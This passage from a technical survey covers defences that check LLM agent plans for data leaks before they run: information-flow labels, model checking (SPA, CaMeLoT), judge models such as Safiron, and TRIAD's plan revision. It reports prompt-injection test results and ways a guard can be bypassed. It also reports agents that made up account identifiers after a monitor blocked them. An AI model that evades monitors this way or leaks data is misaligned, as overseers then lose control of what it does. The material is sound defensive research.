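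This is because flows are transitive. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. Denning showed that, as a result, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure. A year later, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) turned this into a check that a compiler can make before a program runs. The paper's example program reads values from a confidential file, adds up a selection of them, and writes the total and average to another confidential file. It also copies yes-or-no flags between two public files. The check accepts the program because no confidential data reaches a public file. If the last line wrote the total to a public file, the check would reject the program, however many variables the data had passed through.

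The same paper shows that a check of this kind must reject some safe programs. For example, the check rejects "if x is 0, then if x is not 0, copy the secret to a public variable" because the program contains the copy instruction, even though that instruction can never run. No check can predict exactly which instructions a program will reach, so the compiler looks for every flow that the program specifies, including those that can't occur.

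### SPA's check, line by line

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system with six kinds of plan step, uses these ideas to check an agent's whole plan before any step runs. Each value has a confidentiality label and a trust (or integrity) label. When SPA combines values, the result is as confidential as the most confidential input and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy one. SPA allows data to flow to a destination only if the destination is cleared for that level of confidentiality and accepts data with that level of trust.

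In a simplified version of the check, `control` is the label of the decisions that led to the current step. It starts as the label of the user's request.

```
 1  verify(plan, control):
 2    for each step s, in order:
 3      if s fetches a stored result:
 4        if the result has no label: return violation
 5        label[s] = join(stored label, control)
 6      if s asks the isolated model:
 7        label[s] = join(labels of its inputs, control)
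 8      if s calls a tool:
 9        in = join(labels of its inputs, control)
10        if in breaks the tool's policy: return violation
11        label[s] = join(in, the tool's output label)
12      if s shows something to the user:
13        remove any item that breaks the display policy
14      if s is a condition:
15        verify both branches with join(control, test label)
16      if s is a loop:
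17        verify the body with join(control, list label)
18      if a branch or body has a violation: return violation
19    return the labelled plan
```

Lines 3–5 restore the label of a result from an earlier request. Lines 6–7 give the isolated model's answer the labels of everything it used, so a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted.

Lines 8–11 contain the main test, which rejects a tool call if any of its inputs is unsuitable and rejects the whole plan if any call is rejected. Line 11 adds the label that the organisation has set for the tool's output. Lines 12–13 contain the only exception to outright rejection, in which SPA replaces a forbidden item with a marker and still shows the user the rest.

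Lines 14–18 deal with information that an action reveals just by happening. Suppose a plan uploads the public changelog only if a certain person is on the payroll. Anyone who can watch the host learns whether that person works there. The condition depends on Sensitive data, so SPA treats the upload as Sensitive too.

If the condition is false, the missing upload reveals just as much. Denning describes a three-line program that copies a secret yes-or-no value into a variable whose label stays at the lowest level. A tracker that updates labels only for the instructions that run misses this, because the program leaks the value through instructions that don't run. SPA checks both branches beforehand, so the result doesn't depend on which one the agent takes. For a loop, it checks the body once with the label of the whole list.

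Denning points out that rejecting a program before it runs also stops it from leaking data through the error log. Otherwise, a program with access to a secret number could deliberately attempt that many forbidden operations, and its owner could learn the number by counting the errors in the log.

However, SPA labels values and tools, not individual files. Suppose one tool saves the payroll summary as summary.txt and a later step uploads it by its path. The upload step's only inputs are a path and a host name, which the planner wrote into the plan and which carry the label of the user's request. Under SPA's published rules, this step passes if the request is Public, so SPA catches Plan A only if the policy forbids the saving tool from receiving Sensitive data, or if the summary goes to the upload tool as a value. SPA also gives Plans A and B the same answer when they use the same tools, because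 the reading tool has one output label for all files. FIDES comes closer to handling Plan A, because its algorithm lists the stored items that each tool may read and write, and updates their labels after every call. A guard for plans that use files needs this tracking of stored items as well as SPA's treatment of conditions.

### What SPA's tests measured

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, Slack messages, travel and banking. They ran each task without an attack, then did 949 runs with planted instructions, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the right sequence of tools. GPT-5.4-nano wrote the plans and served as the isolated model.

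The paper tests SPA with and without the label checks, and also in an "abstract" mode. In this mode, the planner sees invented descriptions of the tools it might need, and separate software then matches these to real tools. This keeps malicious tool descriptions away from the planner.

| Setup | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tools, no label checks | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
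| Real tools, label checks | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Abstract tools, no label checks | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Abstract tools, label checks | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

Most of the protection in this test came from writing the plan before reading any outside content. Without label checks, only four of the 949 attacks succeeded, all against the same banking task. They caused three unauthorised transfers and one password change. The results therefore show a small benefit from the trust labels. Because none of the four attacks leaked data, the results provide almost no evidence of how well the confidentiality labels catch plans like Plan A.

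The label checks greatly limited what the agent could do. With real tools, about 81% of runs reached execution without the checks and about 37% with them, and the checks rejected about 53%. The loss ranged from 6.25 percentage points in banking tasks to 35 in travel tasks. Abstract mode did worse because the software couldn't match an invented tool to a real one in about three quarters of runs. Some of its successes are also doubtful, since Girrens and Wang found that five banking tasks passed the benchmark's test although the agent had done nothing.

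Girrens and Wang also split the 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, to test whether data stored during one request could cause harm in another. Label checks reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, and successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2%. In two of the attacks counted as successful, SPA had already rejected the plan, so the benchmark's scoring probably explains them. The attack wasn't designed to hide in stored data, and they call for tests with attacks that are.

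### Releasing data on purpose

Many legitimate tasks look like Plan A. A backup reads private files, packs them into an archive and uploads it. A company may publish average pay by department, which an agent has to calculate from the payroll. If the guard rejects every such plan, people will switch it off.

The organisation can allow backups without changing the data's label by setting the backup host's limit to Sensitive. The flow rule will then accept the upload there and still reject it elsewhere. However, the host has to be the right recipient, which is uncertain in Plan F because the account is undeclared.

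Publishing the averages is harder. A join never produces a less strict label than its inputs, so anything calculated from the payroll is Sensitive, even a single number. Somebody has to decide that the result may be Public. This is declassification, a deliberate and recorded lowering of a label. In a plan, it can be a step of its own:

```
{"step": 3, "tool": "declassify",
 "reads": ["/work/tmp/averages.txt"],
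 "new_label": "Public", "approval": "HR-2291"}
```

The guard looks up the approval in a record that the agent can't change. The record should list who gave the approval, for which file, and for which destination. If the approval matches the plan, the guard lowers that file's label and continues with the plan. Every other file keeps its label, and anyone who later investigates a leak can find out who released the data.

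The agent can't be allowed to clear labels itself, because an attacker could plant an instruction telling it to declare the payroll Public. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which tracks untrusted content, makes it a basic assumption that only an explicit procedure outside the model may clear a label, including the label on the model's own output. SPA is the strictest and has no way to raise the trust label of outside data, although Girrens and Wang suggest allowing this in limited cases after an explicit check.

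Approvals also have to be right, which even a carefully built guard can't ensure. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, checks calls with code that comes with mathematical proofs. An agent can request actions but can't issue approvals or change the policy. But the people who set it up still have to classify the sources correctly and control who issues approvals. If they leave out a rule, the monitor can't enforce it. If an attacker has compromised the company directory, the monitor can accept a wrong address while following all its rules.

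When the guard checks the plan, averages.txt doesn't exist yet, so a reviewer can approve the method, "average pay by department", but can't see the result. If a department has only one employee, its average is that person's salary. It is safer for the guard to check the whole plan beforehand but withhold final permission for the upload until the file exists and somebody has read it.

Some releases may not need a person's approval. FIDES adds a value's type to its label, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information while free text has no limit. An organisation could allow yes-or-no answers about Sensitive data to leave, but not summaries. It would also need to limit how many answers a plan may send, because twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities, which is enough to identify an exact salary.

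Another option is to trust the user's intention. Costa and colleagues describe a policy under which an agent may send out confidential data if no untrusted content has influenced the action. This policy, a form of robust declassification, stops planted instructions from causing a release and treats any remaining release as intentional. But agents also make mistakes when all their data is trusted. The coding agents in Glow's report published internal screenshots in public repositories without any planted instruction, so this policy could have allowed those uploads.

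## Verifying plans that branch and loop

The order rule and the flow rule each go through a plan from its first step to its last. But if the plan is a program, different runs can take different steps. This version of Plan A uploads the summary in only one of two branches:

```
text = read_file("/work/payroll.csv")
write_file("/work/tmp/summary.txt", text)
if month_is_closed():
    upload_file("/work/tmp/summary.txt", "files.example.net")
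else:
    notify_user("The summary is ready")
```

The program can run either of two sequences of steps, and only one of them leaks data. A trial run in the middle of the month would follow the harmless sequence, so it would not reveal the leak.

A guard could ignore the `if` and go through the lines from top to bottom, as though all of them ran. That catches this leak. But under the order rule it also rejects a plan that reads the payroll in one branch and uploads the changelog in the other, although no run does both. With loops, going from top to bottom can miss a leak altogether. Suppose summary.txt contains public text when this plan starts:

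```
for month in ["May", "June"]:
    upload_file("/work/tmp/summary.txt", "files.example.net")
    text = read_file("/work/payroll.csv")
    write_file("/work/tmp/summary.txt", text)
```

The upload line comes before the payroll line, so both rules accept the plan. But on the second pass through the loop, the agent uploads the payroll.

Listing every possible sequence of steps soon becomes impractical. Twenty separate `if` statements allow over a million combinations, and a loop over search results may have no fixed maximum length. SPA avoids this for its own label rules by checking both branches. Model checking works for many more kinds of rule.

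### Model checking and the order rule

Model checking determines whether a model of a system satisfies a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify, verify and enforce agent safety, describes the usual kind of model as a finite set of states, the transitions between them, and a list of the facts that hold in each state. For an agent, each transition is one step of the plan, and a state can record how far the plan has got and whether the agent has read a Sensitive file.

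The rules are formulas in temporal logic. CaMeLoT, the checker that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, uses a version called computation tree logic (CTL). Its operators combine A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") with a statement about time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG p | On every path, p always holds |
| AF p | On every path, p eventually holds |
| A[p U q] | On every path, p holds until q becomes true |
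| EF p | On at least one path, p eventually holds |

The order rule for Plan A becomes:

```
AG(sensitive_read → AG ¬outside_upload)
```

Once a step reads a Sensitive file, neither that step nor any later one may send data outside.

The "until" operator can require approval before any outside upload, as in `A[¬outside_upload U approved]`. Under the standard definition, this formula also requires approval to happen eventually, so a plan with no approval step fails even if it uploads nothing. The formula `AG(outside_upload → approved)` avoids this problem, where `approved` stays true once somebody has given approval.

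"Eventually" can express an action the agent must take. For example, `AG(writes_copy → AF deletes_copy)` requires the agent to delete a temporary copy of the payroll after making it. A check on individual calls can't enforce this, because the violation is a missing call.

To test the order rule on the loop above, a checker can explore pairs made up of the next line to run and whether the agent has already read a Sensitive file:

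1. Upload, no Sensitive read yet.
2. Read payroll.csv, no Sensitive read yet.
3. Write summary.txt, Sensitive file read.
4. Upload, Sensitive file read: violation.

The loop has three lines and the fact has two values, so there are at most six line-value pairs, however many months the list contains. A checker can stop when it finds no new pairs.

### How CaMeLoT builds and checks its model

CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's restricted Python program before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the following steps:

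1. **Parse the code.** CaMeLoT divides the program into tool calls, assignments, conditions and loops. It also matches each argument to its name in the tool's definition, so two ways of writing the same call produce the same facts.
2. **Mark where values came from.** Text that the planner wrote into the program is trusted. Below that come values from the user's request, then the output of outside tools, then anything the quarantined model produced. A value made from several others gets the least trusted mark among them.
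3. **Build the states.** Each tool call becomes a state that records the tool, the marks on its arguments and the tools called earlier on the path. A condition becomes a fork whose two branches later merge.
4. **Treat loops as a free choice.** After each pass, the model can either repeat the loop or leave it. This keeps the number of states finite.
5. **Run the checker.** CaMeLoT passes the model to nuXmv, an existing model checker, along with the rules that concern the plan's tools. If every rule holds, CaMeL runs the plan with its usual checks on each call.

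In one worked example, the plan has three calls: the agent reads a chat channel, the quarantined model finds Bob's email address in the messages, and the agent sends a message to that address. The rule is that a message's recipient must be trusted. The address would come from the quarantined model and so be untrusted, which means the third call would break the rule. CaMeLoT therefore rejects the plan before the agent reads anything.

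CaMeLoT also leaves out the test in each `if`, so its model can take either branch at any time and includes some paths that can never happen in practice. The leak rules here must all hold on every path, so an impossible path can cause a false alarm but can't make the checker miss a violation. If a rule instead required only that some path meet a condition, the checker could wrongly accept a plan because an impossible path met it.

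Free choice in loops also adds a path to the model that never leaves the loop, so a rule that a later step must eventually happen will fail unless the checker excludes endless paths.

Leaving out the tests also loses information about leaks through a branch. SPA labels an upload Sensitive if it depends on a condition about the payroll, but CaMeLoT's model doesn't record what a condition depends on. The order rule would still reject such a plan, because the agent reads the payroll before the upload.

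### Turning a counterexample into a repair

When a rule fails, nuXmv returns a path that breaks it, called a counterexample. For Plan A with the branch, that path would read the payroll, write the summary, take the first branch and upload the file. CaMeLoT turns the path into a prompt containing a description of the broken rule, a simplified version of the path, and general repair instructions. The privileged model rewrites the plan and CaMeLoT checks it again, and they repeat this until the plan passes or reaches the attempt limit. A sensible repair to Plan A would drop the upload or add an approval step.

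In one experiment that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions while agents handled customer-service transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as making up account identifiers. The experiment used two relatively small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures. Still, it suggests that an agent needs a permitted alternative as well as a refusal. A repair prompt provides that alternative before the agent has changed anything.

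Repeated attempts at repair could also produce a plan that satisfies the rule and still leaks data. For example, if the rule covers only the upload tool, the planner might replace the upload with a web request. For this reason, SPA doesn't allow a second attempt. CaMeLoT's planner hasn't read any untrusted content, so planted instructions can't steer the repair. But a user or model that intends to leak data would learn which rule blocked the plan.

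Nikolaou and colleagues don't report how often repair succeeds. In their main comparison, they turned it off except when a plan used Python that CaMeLoT couldn't process. Their other tests measured whether the checker accepted or rejected plans.

When a sub-goal fails, *SAGE* (2026), a system for robot tasks, changes only the remaining steps of that sub-goal and keeps the rest of the plan. A guard against leaks could limit repairs in the same way, but it would still have to recheck the whole plan, since a new upload may be unsafe only because of an earlier read.

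### How CaMeLoT compares with CaMeL

In their first experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues tested how many of CaMeL's policies CaMeLoT can apply before execution. CaMeL has 28 policies for the AgentDojo tools that change something, such as sending money or changing a password. CaMeLoT could fully express the part about trusted data in 22 of them. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time.

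They then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no planted instructions:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed a plan that did the task | 42 |
| Both allowed a plan that didn't do the task | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT passed | 9 |
| Only CaMeL passed | 7 |

Excluding the 22 tasks that failed under both systems, the two disagreed on 16 of the remaining 75. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a call based on run-time information, such as who could read a document. CaMeLoT can also be too strict, because it treats a value as untrusted whenever it can't determine the value's source before the plan runs.

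Since there were no attacks, each of the 17 joint blocks stopped something a user had asked for. The experiment therefore shows that CaMeLoT can reach many of CaMeL's decisions earlier, but it doesn't measure how many attacks or leaks CaMeLoT stops.

The second experiment used rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. In a simulated security operations centre, an agent investigates alerts and may disconnect a computer from the network. The seven rules include confirming which computer is affected before disconnecting it, and resolving or escalating every ticket the agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL that only tracked untrusted data caught only the one in which the agent blocked a network address supplied by the quarantined model.

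The result was expected because the rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can check. It confirms that the translation into a model works for these seven rules, none of which concerns confidential data.

They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans from requests designed to produce bad ones. In one request, the user says a colleague has phoned about a suspicious computer, time is short, and the agent should skip the approval. CaMeLoT rejected the bad plans in all four tests, and the simplified CaMeL rejected none. This matters when an employee asks an agent to leak a file, because CaMeL and SPA trust the user's request, while a rule about the order of steps applies regardless of who asked for them.

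### Writing the formulas

Somebody has to translate a policy into formulas, and language models make mistakes when they do it. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and 96.1% of its translations had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, but whenever any model mistranslates a policy, the checker can correctly prove that a plan follows a rule nobody intended.

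CaMeLoT can also derive extra rules from the user's request, to test whether the plan does what the user wanted. The language model chooses from ten rule forms, such as "b only after a", and fills in tool names. Ordinary software then rejects unknown names and writes each rule as a formula. This recovered exactly the right set of required changes for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

For comparison, Nikolaou and colleagues had four models write formulas directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a fully valid set for 96 tasks, while GPT-4.1 nano did so for only 12 and often invented names. This test checked only syntax and names, so a valid formula could still have the wrong meaning. In another 20 cases, each with one correct and one faulty plan, the derived rules accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one.

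A leak rule doesn't need this translation. The organisation can write it once, have an expert review it, and apply it to every plan.

### Confidential data and Plan A

CaMeLoT leaves most confidentiality checks to CaMeL because the planner often lacks the information they require. For example, the people allowed to read a calendar event include its invitees, but the planner usually doesn't have the list of invitees. CaMeL gets that list when it fetches the event.

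Of the 28 tools that change something, CaMeLoT matched CaMeL's confidentiality treatment for 16 and had no equivalent for 12. (The paper gives the second total as 9, but its figures for the four types of task add up to 12.) The two systems overlap only where a tool's output is public. Among the tools that only return data, CaMeLoT matched CaMeL for 19 of 22 travel tools but only 3 of 14 tools for office tasks, which include Plan A.

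CaMeLoT's trust marks don't catch Plan A. As in SPA, the upload's path and host name come from the planner, so CaMeLoT marks both as trusted. One of CaMeLoT's ten forms, "after a, b never occurs", does match the order rule. But a and b are tools, so the rule would forbid any upload after any file read and reject Plan B along with Plan A.

This is a limit of CaMeLoT's model and could be fixed for plans like these. Unlike the guests at a meeting, the label of payroll.csv is available before the plan runs. A guard could add a fact to the model for each file, which is true while the file contains Sensitive data. Reading and writing would update these facts in the same way as the label table in the flow rule. The rule would then be:

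```
AG(outside_upload → ¬sensitive_upload)
```

In the loop example, summary.txt would become Sensitive on the first pass, and the upload on the second pass would break the rule. Plans B and C would pass. If the guard can't determine the readers of some data in advance, it would have to treat that data as Sensitive or wait for a check at run time.

### What a proof covers

If the checker finds no violation, it has proved that no path through the model breaks the rule. This applies to real runs only if the model includes everything the plan can do, the labels are correct, and each tool behaves as described. CaMeLoT treats tool calls as black boxes, so its model includes only the effects somebody has recorded for a tool such as `upload_file`. Plan E would be a single call to run build.py, and a proof about the plan would not cover what the script does.

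In the security operations experiment, for example, one rule requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer, but the formula only tests whether the plan has called the tool `request_ir_approval`. The safe plan calls this tool and then disconnects the computer without checking the answer. The proof is correct, but it only shows that the plan requests approval before disconnecting the computer. Unless the tool itself stops the plan after a refusal, the agent could go ahead even if the person said no.

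Nikolaou and colleagues suggest describing tools by what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. This would allow more precise rules, but the proof would then rely on those descriptions being accurate.

### Checking workflows before anyone uses them

Developers often define an agent's possible steps in advance, as a graph that every request follows. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from four common agent frameworks and checks it before release. The tool turns each rule into a small state machine, like Schneider's two-state machine for "No Send after FileRead", and explores the combinations of graph node and machine state. If it finds no violation, no path through the graph can break the rule. Like CaMeLoT, it assumes that every branch is possible. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how many false alarms this causes.

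They tested it on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves and that included typical mistakes. Five had structural faults such as dead ends, and ten had no step for human approval. The static check also found that one workflow lacked a review of an email draft, which ten random runs of that workflow had not revealed. The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for fast detection as very low because it comes from one small study.

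The rule language has seven forms, and all 15 of the tool's test policies fit them, but the same people designed the language and wrote the policies. None of the forms is "never b after a", which the order rule needs. The closest match combines two prohibitions, so that a workflow may read Sensitive files or upload data but not both. This also rejects a workflow that uploads the changelog before reading the payroll.

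One of the privacy rules requires the agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. An agent could upload the data before anonymising it and still satisfy the rule.

The proof also depends on how the tool interprets the graph. In one framework, the tool identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in the step's name. If the software changes the graph while the agent is running, the proof no longer applies, and somebody has to check the new graph.

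*VeriGuard* (2025) applies formal proof to the guard. A language model turns a description of the agent and a security request into a policy function and formal conditions the function must meet. A verifier then proves that the code meets them. When the agent runs, the function checks each action and can block it, stop the task or prompt the agent to plan again. The proof rules out mistakes in the guard's code, but it doesn't show that a particular plan is safe. If the conditions leave out uploads, a function that meets them can still allow Plan A.

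### Plans that agents assemble as they run

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found none that guaranteed, before execution, the safety of a plan that the agent builds step by step, as ReAct agents do. Their main search ended in May 2026. When they repeated it in September to test their screening, they found ten earlier studies they had missed, so the finding applies only to the studies they included.

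CaMeLoT, which appeared in September 2026, checks a new program for each request, including its branches and loops, so developers don't have to fix the workflow in advance. SPA does the same for its label rules. However, both need a complete program before the first step, so neither can prove anything about a step that the agent hasn't yet decided to take.

A guard can still check each new part of the plan before it runs, but it has to start the new model with facts from the earlier steps, such as which Sensitive files the agent has read and which files now contain copies of their contents. Otherwise, an agent can split Plan A into two plans that each pass the check.

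## Language models as judges of whole plans

The leak rules in the previous sections depend on labels that people write in advance, and they don't take into account what the user asked for. A second language model can help with both problems. It can guess from the name payroll.csv that an unlabelled file contains salaries, and it can compare the plan with the user's request.

### What a judge receives and returns

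Suppose a user asks for a payroll summary and the agent proposes Plan A. The judge's input could look like this:

```
request: Summarise this month's payroll and save the summary.
tools:   read_file, write_file, upload_file
plan:    1. read /work/payroll.csv
         2. write /work/tmp/summary.txt from step 1
         3. upload /work/tmp/summary.txt to files.example.net
```

A good judge would return a verdict, a type of risk and a reason:

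```
verdict: risky
type:    sensitive data privacy violation
reason:  Step 3 sends payroll data to an outside host.
         The user only asked to save it.
```

If the user asks the agent to publish a summary of the changelog, the judge should find no risk in Plan B. But if the user only asks what changed in the latest version, the judge could object to the upload because the user didn't request it. The flow rule would accept Plan B in both cases.

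This comparison doesn't help if an employee asks for the leak, because Plan A then matches the request. The judge also needs the organisation's policy, or it may treat the employee's request as permission.

### Safiron and its training data

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge, Safiron, in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*. A separate model, the adapter, converts plans from formats such as XML or bullet lists into one structure before Safiron judges them. Safiron's prompt contains the user's request, the agent's actions and final reply, a description of the environment, and a list of eight types of risk, including privacy violations, financial loss and unauthorised actions. Safiron explains any risk it finds. Otherwise, it returns the fixed sentence "There are no risks in these actions."

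Few real plans come with safety labels, so Huang and colleagues built a generator called AuraGen to produce them:

1. **Write harmless plans.** AuraGen takes its scenarios from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots and from public lists of MCP servers. A language model writes a plan for each task.
2. **Insert a risk.** A model edits the plan to add a risk of a known type. It uses one of four strategies, each for about a quarter of the data.
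3. **Filter the results.** A scoring model rates each edit from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the new action fits the sequence and whether the label matches it. A small classifier uses these ratings to keep or discard the plan.

The scoring instructions include an example of a well-explained risk in which a database backup is uploaded to a public storage location, so AuraGen's data probably includes leaks similar to Plan A.

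AuraGen produced about 20,000 plans for training, with a median of nine actions and a maximum of about 48. Huang and colleagues started from Ministral-8B, a small open model, and trained it first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The ratio of risky to harmless plans mattered more than the number of plans. Detection of risky plans rose by 15 to 20 percentage points when the mix changed from three harmless plans per risky one to four risky plans per harmless one. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 plans often added only 2 to 5 points.

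### Pre-Exec Bench

To test Safiron, Huang and colleagues made a separate benchmark, Pre-Exec Bench, with 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Eight open models wrote the harmless plans and inserted the risks, often with a different model for each job, so that a judge couldn't rely on the style of one model. Three reviewers checked every pair of plans and kept only the pairs that all three approved. They also removed near-duplicates.

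The paper reports a score called "harmful detection precision", but its formula gives the share of risky plans that the judge caught, which is normally called recall. Together with overall accuracy and the number of plans of each kind, this score also implies how many harmless plans each model wrongly flagged:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans flagged (calculated) | Correct type of risk, among those caught |
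|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | about 95% | 35.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.8% | 97.8% | about 92% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 82.2% | about 54% | 31.9% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | about 49% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | about 31% | 24.7% |
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | about 7% | 64.6% |

A guard that approved every plan would be 59.9% accurate, so GPT-5 was less accurate than using no guard. It caught nearly all the risky plans because it flagged nearly every plan. Two existing guards, Llama Guard 3 and LlamaFirewall, scored below 60%, although neither was built to judge plans.

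Safiron scored 57.0% for its explanations. Another language model, told to "Be LENIENT", graded the explanations, and its grades matched human judgement on all 128 samples that people checked.

Huang and colleagues also tried Safiron on two systems of cooperating agents. For each system, they used 50 harmless plans and 50 risky ones that two people had made by editing harmless plans by hand. With the adapter, Safiron classified over 90% of the plans correctly, somewhat below its benchmark score. The test is small, but it is better evidence than the benchmark that Safiron can recognise risks inserted by people rather than by a model.

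### Newer scores on the same data

Two papers train other small models to judge data like AuraGen's. *DRAFT* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) first compresses the record of an agent's actions into a short internal representation, then has the model judge the original text with this representation beside it. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design. Both aim to keep the model from missing a few risky steps in a long record.

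Without training, the open model Qwen3-8B classified 60.5% of plans correctly, mostly by calling them safe. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples raised this to 90.5%, and DRAFT raised it to 92.1%, so ordinary fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The newer designs helped other models more. Hong and colleagues report gains of 1.6 to 14.6 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model.

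Wang and colleagues apparently used the same data as Hong and colleagues, though the first paper calls it AuraGen and the second calls it Pre-Ex-Bench. Both papers give identical scores for ordinary fine-tuning and for another guard, AgentAuditor. It's unclear whether Safiron scored 94.9% on this same data, so the new results may not be comparable with Safiron's.

### What the scores measure

Every risky plan in Pre-Exec Bench is a harmless plan that a model has edited, so a judge can score well by finding the step that doesn't belong. This skill helps against planted instructions, which often add an unrelated step, but it helps less when every step belongs to the task, as when coding agents published internal screenshots because reviewers needed to see them.

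Requiring the reviewers to agree unanimously makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes borderline plans, which are the hardest for a guard to judge. The benchmark also isn't fully separate from Safiron's training. Huang and colleagues trained AuraGen's filter on the reviewers' decisions to keep or discard benchmark plans, and that filter influenced which plans Safiron learned from.

Wang and colleagues note that AuraGen's data is fully synthetic, and that safe and unsafe cases are harder to separate in two hand-labelled benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. Their scores only partly support the second point. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 80.2% on ASSEBench, ten points below its AuraGen score, but 92.4% on R-Judge.

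The plans in each Pre-Exec Bench pair differ by the inserted risk itself, so a judge could pass by objecting to any upload that the harmless version lacks. A harder test would pair each risky plan with a harmless one that looks almost the same, like Plans A and B. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) generates training data for a different guard this way, matching each risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface wording.

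The judge also has no tool results to read. *StepGuard* (2026) criticises AuraGen for labelling whole plans and for using data that doesn't model what the agent observes after each action. The data for *AgentDoG* (2026), another guard, covers complete chains of tool use. In Plan A, the file's name is enough to raise suspicion. If the salaries were in /work/notes.txt, a judge that sees only the plan would have no reason to suspect that the file contained them. A guard could let the judge read the file first, but then any instructions planted in the file would reach the judge too.

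Safiron's prompt includes the agent's final reply to the user, which a real agent often can't write until its tools have run. A guard that checks plans in advance would have to leave this field empty or fill it with a prediction, and the benchmark score may not hold in either case.

In the benchmark, 40% of plans are risky, far more than most organisations would encounter. Suppose one plan in 1,000 leaks data. With Safiron's error rates, a guard checking 1,000 plans would probably catch the leak but also flag about 67 harmless plans. The headline scores also combine all eight types of risk, so they don't show how well Safiron catches data leaks.

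### Revising a plan instead of refusing it

If the user asked only for a saved summary, the first two steps of Plan A are useful and only the upload is wrong. A guard that rejects the whole plan stops the leak but leaves the user without a summary. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a framework intended to keep the useful steps.

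TRIAD works with ReAct agents, so it checks the plan for the next action instead of a complete list. Its judge, Tri-Guard, receives the user's task, the available tools, everything that has happened so far and the proposed action. It returns written feedback and one of three decisions:

- **Proceed:** the agent runs the action.
- **Update:** the agent receives the feedback and proposes a new action, which Tri-Guard checks again. The agent gets at most three attempts.
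- **Refuse:** the agent explains its refusal and stops.

In Plan A, Tri-Guard should allow the read and the write, then return "update" when the agent proposes the upload. The agent could then finish by telling the user where the summary is. *OSGuard* (2026) also returns feedback on blocked actions to agents that operate a computer's interface.

Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard from Qwen3.5-9B. They built the training data from 5,288 records of agents at work, for which GPT-5.4 wrote the feedback and decisions. They discarded GPT-5.4's answers when the decision didn't match what the agent had done.

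Their main test combines 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. The following results are for an agent using Qwen3-32B, with the instructions planted in the output of a tool:

| Judge used in TRIAD | Successful attacks | User's task completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.49% | 1.57% | 0.34% |
| Safiron | 61.08% | 8.06% | 30.78% |
| TS-Guard | 4.24% | 0.59% | 94.63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without extra training | 4.75% | 4.80% | 88.65% |
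| Tri-Guard | 6.05% | 61.59% | 13.90% |

TS-Guard, which judges single tool calls, stopped slightly more attacks than Tri-Guard, but the agent finished almost no user tasks with it and completed far more work with Tri-Guard. Stricter judges such as TS-Guard may still be preferable for an organisation that mainly fears leaks.

Safiron's result is much worse than its benchmark score suggests, perhaps partly because it learned to judge complete plans and TRIAD gave it one step at a time. Even a correct warning doesn't help if the agent carries on anyway. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues found that existing guards detected 58.6% of attacks on average, but fewer than 37.3% of the detected attacks were blocked.

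Across four agents, Tri-Guard reduced successful attacks of this kind from 69.0% to 7.8% and raised task completion from 41.5% to 72.7%. The benefit was smaller for the agent using GPT-5.1, which already resisted most of these attacks. Its rate of successful attacks fell from 27.4% to 11.4%, and its completion rate rose from 70.4% to 72.8%. These results cover many kinds of attacker goal and include no separate figures for data leaks.

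Of 1,885 "update" decisions, 93.4% led to a final decision after one more attempt, but each check adds a call to Tri-Guard and each revision adds a call to the agent. The planted text also stays in the agent's context during the revision, whereas CaMeLoT's planner never receives it.

### Writing checks as code and rewriting the plan

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, have language models write the checks. Their system, EVOLVE, works in stages:

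1. One model reads the request and the intended actions, and decides whether they involve a risk that needs a special check. If so, it writes the check as a Python program.
2. A second model looks for a similar program in a library and merges the two.
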